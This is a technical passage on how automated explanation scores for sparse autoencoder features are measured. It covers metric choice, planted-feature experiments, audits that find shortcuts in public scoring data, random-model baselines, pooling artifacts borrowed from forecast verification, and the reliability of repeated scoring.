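The effect of over-broad explanations is clearer in the individual settings than in the averages. With only the 1,000 ImageNet classes, nearly every score is close to perfect, since the wrong explanation for a "golden retriever" unit is another class, such as "teapot". Adding 400 broader categories, such as "dog", and units for them lowers recall from 1.00 to 0.08 and balanced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.75, but F1 only to 0.88. For GPT-2 small, where the wrong explanations are other single tokens, balanced accuracy and even recall do better than F1. A benchmark without broader alternatives would therefore provide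 little evidence against using recall.

The ROC figures need some caution because they may reflect a software error. By the paper's definition, ROC area equals balanced accuracy when the labels are yes or no, but in the extra-labels simulation at a firing rate of 10%, ROC area fell by 0.084 and balanced accuracy by 0.056. This discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding, since both drops shrink towards zero as firing becomes rarer.

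### How well the tests represent real explanations

When a real explanation is too broad, the extra images it covers are related to the correct ones rather than random. For example, explaining a dog unit as "animal" adds images of cats and horses. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra-labels test on the 1,000 ImageNet class units, replacing each class with the smallest broader category in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

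| Score | Random extra labels | Real broader category |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 100% | 99.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0% | 64.5% |
| ROC area | 17.5% | 52.1% |
| Recall | 0% | 0% |

The paper calls the results "essentially identical". The same scores do pass, but the figures differ. Balanced accuracy probably improves because many WordNet categories more than double the number of labels. Each class makes up 0.1% of the images, so a category must add about two more classes to lower balanced accuracy by 0.001. The size of the category matters more here than whether its members are related.

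The choice of units is a larger limitation. None of them is a sparse autoencoder feature, and six of the eight settings use classifier outputs or units trained to detect a given concept. For the hidden neurons, nobody knows the correct explanation. The experiments instead treat the label with the highest intersection over union as correct, which gives that score and F1 an advantage in those settings. The labels are also nearly free of error, whereas a language-model scorer's mistakes can outnumber a rare feature's firings.

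Still, the simulations and algebra do not depend on the type of unit, so the failures should carry over to sparse features, though it is less certain that the successes will. The paper describes passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both, but adding 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute units ruined its ranking of explanations. Its precision-recall area fell from 0.90 to 0.04 according to the table, or from 0.99 to 0.01 according to the text. No other score changed. Cosine similarity depends on a unit's average activation, so a unit with a high average seems to match any concept that is nearly always present. The problem should be smaller for sparse features, whose activations are mostly zero, but correlation avoids it altogether by subtracting the average first.

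### Planted features

Researchers can also generate artificial activation vectors from features they choose themselves. They pick random directions as the "true" features, decide how often each one fires, and add up the active ones to make each vector. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these vectors and compare the features it learns with the true ones.

This work swaps precision and recall relative to explanation scoring. It treats the autoencoder's feature as a classifier for the planted concept, so precision is the share of the feature's firings on which the concept is present. When the concept is used as an explanation to predict the feature's firings, that share is recall. F1 is the same either way.

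Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted 16,384 features and trained dictionaries of 4,096 learned features. The best dictionary had an average F1 of about 0.88. Allowing more learned features to be active at once raised their recall as classifiers of the planted features and lowered their precision. An explanation that names the planted feature therefore predicts too many firings when few learned features are active, and misses more firings when many are.

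They also trained ordinary supervised classifiers on the 4,096 most frequent planted features. The classifiers had an average ROC area of 0.9999 and an accuracy of 0.9998, but a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. The ROC area alone leaves almost no room to measure an improvement, even though about one in fifty predicted firings was false.

Balanced tests can reach their ceiling just as early. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 dictionaries on the same planted features and tested whether a small classifier using 16 dictionary features could detect when a planted feature was firing. On balanced sets, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every dictionary, even though the average similarity between the learned and planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Balancing may explain the high accuracy, but so may the classifier, which can compensate for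 a feature that fires too often by combining several features and setting its own threshold.

Rare features are also the hardest to learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features with firing rates from about 6% down to three in a million. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The dictionaries still explained 71% of the variance.

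A smaller experiment in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows how a feature acquires exceptions. The experiment used four planted features, including a parent that fires 25% of the time and a child that fires 5% of the time, always together with the parent. The autoencoder learned a feature that fires for the parent except when the child is present. When both are present, this saves one active feature, because the child's feature can represent both.

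An explanation that names the parent is then too broad for the learned feature. It covers 25% of cases while the feature fires on 20%, so recall is 1, precision is 0.8, F1 is 0.89 and balanced accuracy is 0.97. If both planted features were a hundred times rarer, F1 would still be 0.89 but balanced accuracy would be 0.9997.

Chanin and colleagues found the same behaviour in Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of words as known labels. One feature seems to fire on words that start with S and has an F1 of 0.81 for that concept, but it does not fire on "short", which has its own feature. False alarms from the explanation "words starting with S" are therefore concentrated on particular words, so a random sample of passages where the feature does not fire could easily miss them.

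Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such gaps without using explanations. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a feature fires and asked for ten similar ones. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages. People judged 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples, so poor imitation does not fully explain the failures. Some features therefore score highly even though any natural description of them would be too broad.

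None of the planted-feature experiments tests a written explanation. As Chanin points out, automated interpretation needs real text, and planted features have none. These experiments show how scores behave when the truth is known, but not how well a language model applies an explanation.

### The conflict with base-rate independence

All five scores that pass the two label tests depend on the base rate. Recall, balanced accuracy and ROC area are independent of it, as Ferro and Stephenson want a measure of forecasting skill to be, but all three fail to detect over-general explanations.

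Oikarinen and colleagues compare two explanations of one unit on the same data, whereas Ferro and Stephenson compare one forecasting system at two base rates. In the first comparison, the base rate is the same for both explanations, so it cannot favour either, and only the amount of text or images each covers changes.

A test of base-rate independence would keep the explanation and scorer fixed and remove half of the firing items at random. With explanation A from the worked example, F1 would fall from 0.67 to 0.60, correlation would fall by about as much, and balanced accuracy would stay at 0.80. The scores that pass the label tests would therefore fail this one.

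Frequency matching, which Ferro and Stephenson recommend but the label tests omit, removes part of the conflict. Suppose random additions double the number of positive labels in a perfect explanation. A tester who cannot tell the correct labels from the added ones would have to discard half of all the labels at random to match the unit's firing frequency, which leaves a recall of 0.5. For a rare unit, balanced accuracy then falls from 1 to about 0.75, however rare the unit is. It falls equally far when half the labels are missing, because the random predictions that replace them almost never coincide with a firing. Matched balanced accuracy would therefore pass both tests.

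EDI benefits less from matching. When the labels double, matched EDI falls from 1 to 0.83 for p = 0.001 but only to 0.89 for p = 0.00001, so the drop slowly shrinks toward zero as firing becomes rarer. Frequency bias doesn't need this adjustment because it is 2 when the labels double and 0.5 when half are missing, whatever the base rate.

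## Audits of public scoring data

### What to compare a score with

Meteorologists measure skill against a reference forecast. The usual references are the long-run average and persistence (no change). The general formula is

skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

A forecaster with a skill of 0 did no better than the reference, and one with a negative skill did worse. The Brier skill score has this form, with the base rate as the reference. Applying the formula to balanced accuracy, with random guessing (0.5) as the reference, gives the Peirce score.

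Interpretability papers mostly compare their scores with random guessing. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested explanations of 100 neurons on ten firing and ten silent passages each. Mean accuracy was 0.866 for a model with sparse neurons and 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. The paper calls this a 43% improvement, a figure that measures accuracy from zero. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the sparse model's margin above that is 3.5 times the ordinary model's. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) calculates that a rule firing at random would score at most 0.5, well below the 0.75 the paper requires to call a parameter interpretable.

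Guessing is a weak reference for judging an explanation, because a scorer can use information besides the explanation, such as the passages themselves and how the tester chose and marked them. Several stricter references are possible.

| Reference | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | the scorer has some information about the items |
| A rule that uses only how the tester built the items | the score is higher than the test's construction alone could give |
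| The same scorer with another feature's explanation | the content of the explanation matters |
| The same pipeline applied to a random model or random directions | the score depends on what training produced |

### Answers hidden in the marks

Chen tested public scoring data with "explanation-free" rules, which use neither the explanation nor the text. The main dataset was 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stored for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. In each run, a language model judged whether the marked tokens in 25 windows fitted an explanation.

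In a firing window, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the window's maximum. In a silent window, it marks as many tokens as the feature fires on in an average firing window, rounded up. That average includes firings below the 30% threshold, which the software doesn't mark, so silent windows usually have more marks (3.6 on average, against 1.9 in firing windows). In one run, every silent window had two marks and every firing window had one.

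A rule that answers "yes" whenever the number of marks differs from n had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which were given the explanation. The models' skill is 0.68 relative to random guessing and −4.2 relative to the counting rule.

The rule is open to the objection that it uses n, which comes from the feature's activations, so Chen also tried a rule that returns "yes" when a window has fewer marks than the most heavily marked window in the run. Chen found this version after seeing the data, but then tested it unchanged on 500 new features.

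| Fuzzing data | Told n | Not told n | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 500 features | 0.969 | 0.905 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2, 500 new features | 0.959 | 0.902 | 0.844 |
| Gemma 2, 12 features | 0.981 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

The GPT-2 result also held on the new features. The 27 runs for Gemma 2 were too few to tell whether the rule without n beats the language models. Even without n, the rule uses all 25 windows at once, while the scorer gets five at a time, so the comparison shows how much information the items contain, not what a language model could easily have noticed.

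The stored runs do not record which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed them. Running a copy of the scoring software on 2,030 stored runs gave the same marks on every item and the same order of items as Neuronpedia had stored. This is good evidence for the reconstruction, although nobody outside Neuronpedia knows which version of the software it ran.

Chen also proves a limit on all such rules. Let TV be the total variation distance between the marks on firing and silent items, which is the largest difference in probability that the two groups give to any set of mark patterns. No rule that reads only the marks can have a balanced accuracy above

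(1 + TV) / 2

For example, if 90% of firing windows have one mark, and the other firing windows and all non-firing windows have two, TV is 0.9 and the limit is 0.95. If the marks have the same distribution in firing and non-firing windows, TV is zero and no such rule can beat guessing.

EleutherAI's current software has a similar flaw. In 32-token windows where the feature doesn't fire, it always marks the token at index 24, but it marks that token in only 4.3% of windows where the feature fires. Answering "yes" only when that token is unmarked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978. SAEBench avoids this problem because its detection test shows passages without marks.

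### Answers hidden in position and order

The stored GPT-2 windows are 17 tokens long and cut around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of the firing windows. A "simulation" that predicts 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the others has an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations.

If the feature fires nowhere except on the centre token, the correlation of this rule is

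r = √[(1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²)]

where π is the share of tokens at the centre, here 1/17, and κ is the standard deviation of the centre activations divided by their mean. Take 20 firing windows with equal peaks and five silent ones. Then κ is 0.5 and r is 0.89, whatever the feature responds to.

For each neuron, OpenAI's 2023 data on GPT-2 XL list the five sequences on which it fires most strongly, then the random ones, so a sequence's position indicates how strongly the neuron fires on it. On 400 neurons, predicting 1 throughout the first five sequences and 0 elsewhere gives a mean correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations from the explanations. GPT-4 did not see the order, so it could not have used this information.

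To see how much credit comes from the choice of sequence, Chen splits each activation into the average for its sequence and the token's deviation from that average. The deviations in a sequence add up to zero, so they are uncorrelated with the averages, and the pooled correlation becomes a sum of two terms:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between real and predicted deviations within sequences, and r_b is the correlation between real and predicted sequence averages, weighted by length. η² is the share of the real activations' variance that lies between sequences, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

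Suppose a neuron's activations are 0, 0, 0, 4 in one sequence and 0, 0, 0, 0 in another. One-seventh of the variance lies between the sequences, so η is 0.38. A simulation that predicts 1 for every token of the first sequence and 0 for every token of the second also scores 0.38, although it doesn't identify which token activates the neuron. A simulation that predicts 0, 0, 4, 0 for the first sequence and 0 for every token of the second places the activation in the right sequence but on the wrong token, and scores −0.14.

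No prediction that is constant within each sequence can score above η. Across the 400 neurons, η averages 0.288, so predicting each sequence's true mean activation would score well above GPT-4's 0.160. But those means come from the real activations, which no scorer has, so a scorer with only sequence-level knowledge may not reach η.

The split also helps in interpreting differences between scorers. Jev, the commercial model that Chen used as a scorer, had a mean correlation of 0.197 on these neurons, 0.037 above GPT-4. Of that lead, 0.027 came from the between-sequence term and 0.010 from the within-sequence term. An explanation such as "legal documents" should earn credit for identifying the right sequences, but one can't tell from a pooled score whether the simulator could also find the right token.

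### Whether the scorers used these clues

A scorer can do worse than the counting rule even when its whole score comes from the explanation. To test whether the marks had helped, Chen gave each silent window the marks of a firing window of the same length, which reduced the counting rule's score to 0.499. Chen also ran Llama 3.1 70B locally, one of the two models used for almost all of the stored GPT-2 runs. It scored 0.861 on the original items, and the new marks changed that by −0.001 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.003). Its skill relative to the counting rule rose from −3.5 to about 0.72, although its answers were no better. The original items were a poor test, but Llama's score did not depend on their flaw.

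Another model, Gemma 3 27B, improved by 0.028 with the new marks, so the original marks had not helped it either. This result is less reliable because the software could not read the format of a quarter of the model's responses.

The evidence on position is less clear. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which made the other half of the stored judgements, accepted firing windows 24 percentage points less often when the ninth token had no mark. For Llama, the difference in the stored runs was 4 points, which could be chance. Windows that peak away from the centre may be harder to judge, but then Llama should have had more trouble with them too.

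Chen also built 64-token windows from web text for 49 of the features. For each feature, five windows contained a firing at a random position and five were chosen at random. The rule that always predicts the centre token scored 0.003 on these windows. The next table compares Jev's scores using the correct explanations with Jev's scores using explanations that Chen had shuffled between features.

| Test | Correct explanation | Shuffled explanation |
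|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 49 features, new windows (correlation) | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Simulation, 400 neurons, OpenAI's data (correlation) | 0.197 | 0.017 |
| Detection, 50 features, stored windows (balanced accuracy) | 0.803 | 0.504 |

On the new windows, 0.285 of the 0.331 came from within sequences, so Jev was mostly finding the right tokens. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the correct explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Shuffling is the most direct of these tests because it changes only the explanation, but it is a lenient test of whether an explanation is too broad. Another feature's explanation is usually about something unrelated, so "stop" would easily beat it for the feature that fires on "*stop* after *don't*".

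Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best rule that doesn't use the explanation, and the score with a shuffled explanation doesn't beat that rule. The second condition seems more important. On OpenAI's data, Jev scores below the 0.288 ceiling, but its score falls by more than 90% when the explanations are wrong, so the explanations matter.

Jev's average correlation was higher on the stored windows, at 0.478, than on the new ones. An experiment separately varied two possible causes, window length and centring of the peak. Using 17 tokens instead of 64 raised the score by 0.084, while centring made almost no difference (−0.006). Shorter windows probably score higher partly because one firing token is a larger share of the window, and this higher base rate raises the correlation.

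These clues do not appear to have changed which features score best. Jev's scores on the stored windows had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the new windows, and 0.51 with the scores of the rule that always predicts the centre. Chen had decided in advance to report harm only if the second correlation was clearly larger. It is hard to know how much weight to give this result, because the size of reordering that the test could detect is unknown. When Chen planted a centre clue in the windows of about half the features, the test reported harm in none of 200 trials. But the planted clue barely changed the ranking even when every feature had it, so there was little harm to find.

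### Random models and random directions

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They explained 100 features from each autoencoder and measured the explanations' ROC area on fuzzing.

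In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation. The scores then fell nearly to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, and earlier work on a one-layer model had found that scores distinguished trained from random versions well.

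A random network can still have features that are easy to explain, because it receives a given word as the same vector each time, and an autoencoder can recover that word from the network's output. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token, and three bits if it is spread evenly over eight. Features of random models had low entropy at every depth, while features of trained models fired on more varied tokens in later layers. Some features of trained models had both high entropy and high scores, but no features of random models did.

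If a feature fires on the word "papers" and the explanation names that word, a high score is correct, even if the model has learned nothing. A high score is therefore not evidence of learned computation. A fairer reference for testing that would be a rule that lists the few tokens on which the feature fires most often, since an explanation of an abstract feature should beat such a list.

Some printed examples also have very loose explanations. In one random model, a feature's strongest activations are all on "small", but its explanation covers adjectives of size and the nouns they describe. Another feature fires on "Stark", as in "Tony Stark", but its explanation is about people or entities with authority over something. Such breadth would lower the ROC area only slightly for a rare feature.

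Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model, Gemma 2 2B, and compared an ordinarily trained autoencoder with a "soft-frozen" version, in which each decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. For 200 features of each version, GPT-4o mini wrote explanations and judged 50 passages where the feature fired and 50 random passages where it was silent. Mean accuracy was 0.90 for the ordinary version and 0.87 or 0.88 for the soft-frozen one (the paper gives both). These explanation scores come from a single training run. The researchers conclude that such scores cannot certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, but they call this a criticism of current evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs".

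There is good reason to discount the comparison, because a soft-frozen vector can change a lot while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction. A unit vector w₀ can move to 0.8w₀ + 0.6y, where y is any perpendicular unit vector, and then has a cosine of 0.6 with y. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen vector can align strongly with a real feature.

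More importantly, the encoder, not the decoder, determines when a feature fires, and the encoder was still trained in the soft-frozen version. An explanation score concerns firing, so the relevant baseline is the version with random, frozen encoder vectors. Only about 30% of that version's features scored above 0.7, which suggests that the score depends on what the encoder has learned.

Measures based on labelled concepts may separate trained from untrained dictionaries better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched features to human labels on two sets of images and scored the matches by F1. Scores were clearly lower for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations than for the trained autoencoder. An untrained autoencoder is easier to distinguish from a trained one than a soft-frozen autoencoder is, because no part of an untrained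 autoencoder has adapted to the data.

### The limits of existing data

An audit can prove that a test was open to shortcuts by finding one rule that exploits them. Showing that a scorer took a shortcut requires new runs with altered items, as in Chen's experiment with the marks. Repeating the original test would not expose a clue that is present every time. Chanin notes more generally that a metric can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing.

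Stored data also contain only the cases that somebody chose to test. Each GPT-2 run has five silent windows, and even zero false alarms in five windows is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 45%. Pooling features gives a better estimate of the average rate. In Chen's local run, Llama's false-alarm rate averaged 2.7% over the 500 features, which together with its balanced accuracy implies a recall of about 0.75. For a feature with p = 0.001, those averages would mean a precision below 3%. But pooling cannot show which explanations cause the false alarms. The results could also differ for other dictionaries, and Chen found no other with stored runs on this scale.

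*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) examined five papers that switch off one feature and measure the effect on the model's output. None reported the token at which the effect was measured. Noël notes that the researchers may have controlled for this without reporting it, which a survey of papers cannot detect.

A low stored score can also mean either that the explanation is poor or that the feature has no simple description. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* avoids this problem by testing features directly, without written explanations.

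Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that observations of a model on natural text do not in general determine its response to an intervention. Two models can give identical outputs on all natural text and still react differently when someone pushes their activations in a direction that such text never produces. In experiments on four pairs of models and dictionaries, they switched off single features and tried to predict whether the probability of the model's answer would rise or fall. Predictions from observed correlations were right in 17–35% of cases, while predictions from the model's gradients were right in 91–97%. An explanation that perfectly predicts when a feature fires may therefore poorly predict the effect of switching the feature off.

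## Comparing scores between features and between dictionaries

Researchers mostly use explanation scores to rank features or to compare dictionaries, and both uses combine features that fire at very different rates. Meteorologists found that combining forecasts from wet and dry places can make the forecasts appear skillful when they are not.

### Skill that comes from the mix

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands, one warmer than the other, where forecasters draw a temperature at random from their own island's long-run distribution. The event is a temperature above zero. The forecasts have no skill on either island, but when both islands go into one table, the Brier skill score, the ROC area and the Gilbert score all show skill, and they show more of it as the difference between the islands' climates grows. If the islands' means are one standard deviation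 above and below zero, the pooled Peirce score is 0.47. Both the event and forecasts of it are more common on the warm island, so pooling the islands makes the forecasts look skilful.

The same thing can happen with two features. Suppose a scorer always answers "yes" for a common feature X and always answers "no" for a rare feature Y.

| | X | Y | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows on which it fires | 100 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 | 101 of 2,000 |
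| Recall | 1 | 0 | 0.990 |
| False-alarm rate | 1 | 0 | 0.474 |
| Peirce score | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |

The pooled Peirce score is about the same as Finley's, and the pooled odds ratio of 111 is more than twice his, even though the scorer cannot distinguish firing windows from silent ones. To get these scores, it only has to identify which feature fires more often, which it can often do from the explanations, since commas are more common than the surname Stark. This is real information about the features, but it doesn't help anyone predict where either one fires.

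Pooling also gives common events more weight. In a second example from Hamill and Juras, the Gilbert score is about zero on one island and 0.53 on the other, where the event is eleven times as common. The pooled score is 0.50, because over 98% of the hits come from the second island. For real US rainfall forecasts from 25 winters, the pooled Gilbert score was 0.415, but it was about 0.28 when Hamill and Juras scored places with similar climates together and then averaged the results.

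Balanced test sets prevent the false skill in the table. If the tester uses 50 firing and 50 silent windows for each feature, the same answers give a pooled Peirce score of zero. Balancing still has the drawback for precision described earlier.

### Five remedies

The simplest remedy is to score each feature separately and average the scores. *Beyond Token Scale* does this for 1,000 explanations per dictionary, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports the mean over 100 features. Always answering "yes" or always answering "no" then gives an average Peirce score of zero. But always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.18 for X and 0.002 for Y, so a dictionary whose features fire more often has a higher baseline average F1. Averaging also gives Y as much weight as X, although Y's recall is measured on one firing and can only be 0 or 1. Hamill and Juras warn that such averages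 may be sensitive to outliers.

Another remedy is to group features by firing rate. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this when testing how well a classifier can predict a feature's activation from a text's embedding, because both the baseline accuracy and the number of positive examples depend on how often the feature fires. Even within a group, some features were much more predictable than others. Grouping gives up the single headline number and leaves fewer features for each comparison. The tester should still average within groups instead of pooling. For two rare features, one firing k times as often as the other, "always yes" for the commoner and "always no" for the rarer earns a pooled Peirce score of about

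(k − 1) / [2(k + 1)]

which is 0.41 for a tenfold difference and 0.17 for a twofold one.

A tester can also use each feature's recall and false-alarm rate to calculate what its precision would be at one common base rate, say 1%. Whether this is fair depends on what causes the false alarms. The next table compares two faults, each at two firing rates, with perfect recall in every case.

| Fault | Firing rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Precision | Precision restated at 1% |
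|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation covers twice as much text as it should | 0.1 | 0.944 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Explanation covers twice as much text as it should | 0.001 | 0.9995 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Scorer wrongly says "yes" to 1% of silent text | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Scorer wrongly says "yes" to 1% of silent text | 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Restating precision works well for careless scorer errors, which happen at the same rate for every feature. It works badly for over-broad explanations, because it gives two equally broad ones very different scores. F1 and ordinary precision work well for over-broad explanations but badly for careless errors. No column works well for both faults, so a tester has to know which is more common before choosing a column.

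Hamill and Juras suggest equalizing the base rates by changing the event, for instance from "above zero" to "above this island's median". They acknowledge that the new event may not be the one the researcher wanted to study. For features, the tester could count only the strongest activations, up to one window in a thousand. That wouldn't work for a feature that fires more rarely than that, and it would discard 99% of X's firings.

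The last remedy is to report recall, the false-alarm rate and the base rate for each feature, with confidence intervals. CAWCR's guide warns that pooling can mask variations, and it lists bootstrapping among the usual ways to calculate the intervals. Three numbers per feature do not produce a ranking, and the intervals from current tests are very wide. For example, eight hits on ten firing passages are compatible with a recall from 44% to 97%. But readers can calculate any of the other scores from these three numbers, which they could not recover from an average.

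Hamill and Juras also advise checking that forecasts without skill score zero. A tester comparing dictionaries can do this by giving a scorer only each feature's firing rate.

### Scoring the same features again

A score that changes each time the test is repeated is of little use for ranking features, even if it is fair. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this variation for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and "purity", which measures whether a feature's strongest activations fall on passages that a judge says express the explanation. They changed one part of the procedure at a time: the corpus, the random draw of passages, the model that wrote the explanation, or the explanation's wording. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

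They report the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

"Within" means the variation in one feature's score when the procedure changes. If true scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 across features and each repetition adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ICC is 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC of 0.75 or more good and one below 0.5 poor. Estimated ICCs can fall slightly below zero when features differ no more than they would by chance. Each cell lists the Pythia value first and the Apertus value second.

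| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus (four) | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw (five) | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer (two) | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording (four versions) | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

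Rewording an explanation hardly affects its score, except in fuzzing, but drawing new passages affects it a great deal. For one feature, five draws led to nearly identical explanations, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Low agreement between corpora is less worrying, because a feature may really behave differently in computer code and in Wikipedia articles. But agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, both general collections of web text.

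The average simulation score over all features was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five Pythia draws, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 in the five Apertus draws. Choosing passages independently for some 200 features could not move the averages that far, let alone in the same pattern for two unrelated models. Something common to each draw must have shifted all the scores together, possibly a random seed that picked the same ranks from every feature's list of passages. The version of the ICC used for draws counts such shifts as disagreement, even though they leave the ranking of features unchanged. By a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations, removing the shifts raises the ICC only to about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. The rankings were therefore unreliable, but the large shifts in the average may be specific to this experiment.

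Detection has a simpler problem. With ten firing and ten silent passages, one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, and the sampling error is about 0.07 if false alarms are few. The features' scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.06, so chance alone could account for most of the differences between them. More passages should help. If errors are independent, the reliability of an average over m draws is

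m × ICC / [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

By this formula, detection would need 14 draws to reach 0.75 on Pythia and 40 on Apertus.

### Top-ten lists and dictionary averages

A low ICC is especially damaging for lists of the "most interpretable" features. Suppose scores are normally distributed and a tester ranks 239 features twice, with an ICC of 0.18. On average, fewer than one of the first top ten would appear in the second top ten, compared with 0.4 by chance. This matches the overlap that van der Ben and colleagues observed for detection on Pythia, which was 2.1 times chance. Under the same assumption, only about four of the ten would reappear with an ICC of 0.75. Real lists can be more stable, perhaps because a few features score far above the rest. When only the wording changed, about nine of Pythia's top ten for detection stayed the same.

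They propose checking that the scores are stable before using them. The tester repeats the scoring, preferably with new draws, and requires an ICC of at least 0.5 and an overlap between top lists of at least twice the chance level. The second threshold is too lenient, because top-ten lists from 239 features can meet it while sharing less than one feature on average.

Scores averaged over a dictionary are much steadier, because errors in individual features' scores tend to cancel. Across the four corpora, Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. A researcher can therefore have a fairly reliable average for a dictionary without knowing which of its features have good explanations.

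Whether such averages can show that one autoencoder design is better than another is a separate question. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three designs and divided the variation in scores among five sources. Corpus, draw, explainer and wording together outweighed design for every metric and both models. For simulation on Pythia, for example, their table attributes 50% to the draw, 38% to the corpus and 2% to the design. Design's largest share was 15%, for detection on Apertus. (The text of the paper gives somewhat different percentages.)

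These shares don't mean that differences between designs are negligible. The published percentages add up to about 100 with no share for differences between features, so they describe only the variation among the five sources. They also seem to mix changes in individual scores with changes in averages. On Pythia, the mean detection score varied almost as much across draws (0.611 to 0.629) as across designs (0.657 to 0.678), yet the draw accounts for 20% of the variation and the design for 1%. Much of the draw's share must come from changes in individual features' scores that cancel out in the average.

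The Apertus results are better evidence for caution. The BatchTopK design had a mean detection score of 0.70, while the other two designs had 0.62. That gap is at least half a standard deviation, although the paper calls all the design effects on Apertus small. But the same BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.69 in the corpus experiment and 0.62 in the explainer experiment, apparently with the same corpus, explainer and scorer. The experiments used different samples of features, but with more than 200 in each, chance is an unlikely explanation for the 0.07 difference. If two runs on one dictionary can differ by that much, a difference of 0.08 between dictionaries is weak evidence about their designs.

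### When many features share a label

Scoring each explanation separately also cannot show whether it identifies one feature or fits many. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, Jordan McCann examined 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that experts had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features, at 18 combinations of layer and component. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 = 9.5 bits, and the labels supplied 6.65. With 2.85 bits missing, a reader who knows the label is still, in effect, choosing among about seven features.

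These numbers probably overstate the problem for a whole dictionary. The most common labels mostly concern singular and plural nouns and verbs, so the experts had evidently concentrated on grammar. Some of their notes also distinguish features that share a label, with remarks such as "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts", which a longer explanation could have included. On the other hand, McCann expects language models to give different features the same label more often than the experts did, because the models are given fewer activations, but has not tested this.

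McCann's discrimination score measures how well the explanation of a feature f distinguishes it from the k features whose firings overlap most with f's. For each neighbour g, the tester draws pairs of texts, one on which only f fires and one on which only g fires. A judge reads f's explanation and states how likely f is to fire on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher probability to the text on which f fires, averaged over the neighbours.

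This score is close to a ROC area with the neighbours' texts as hard negatives, so it does not depend directly on how often f fires. The judge must give fine-grained probabilities because the formula counts a tie as a failure. If the judge answered only "yes" or "no", the explanation "plural nouns" would score near zero against another plural-noun feature, not the 0.5 that McCann gives for such a case. The score is undefined when g fires wherever f does, because no text then activates f alone.

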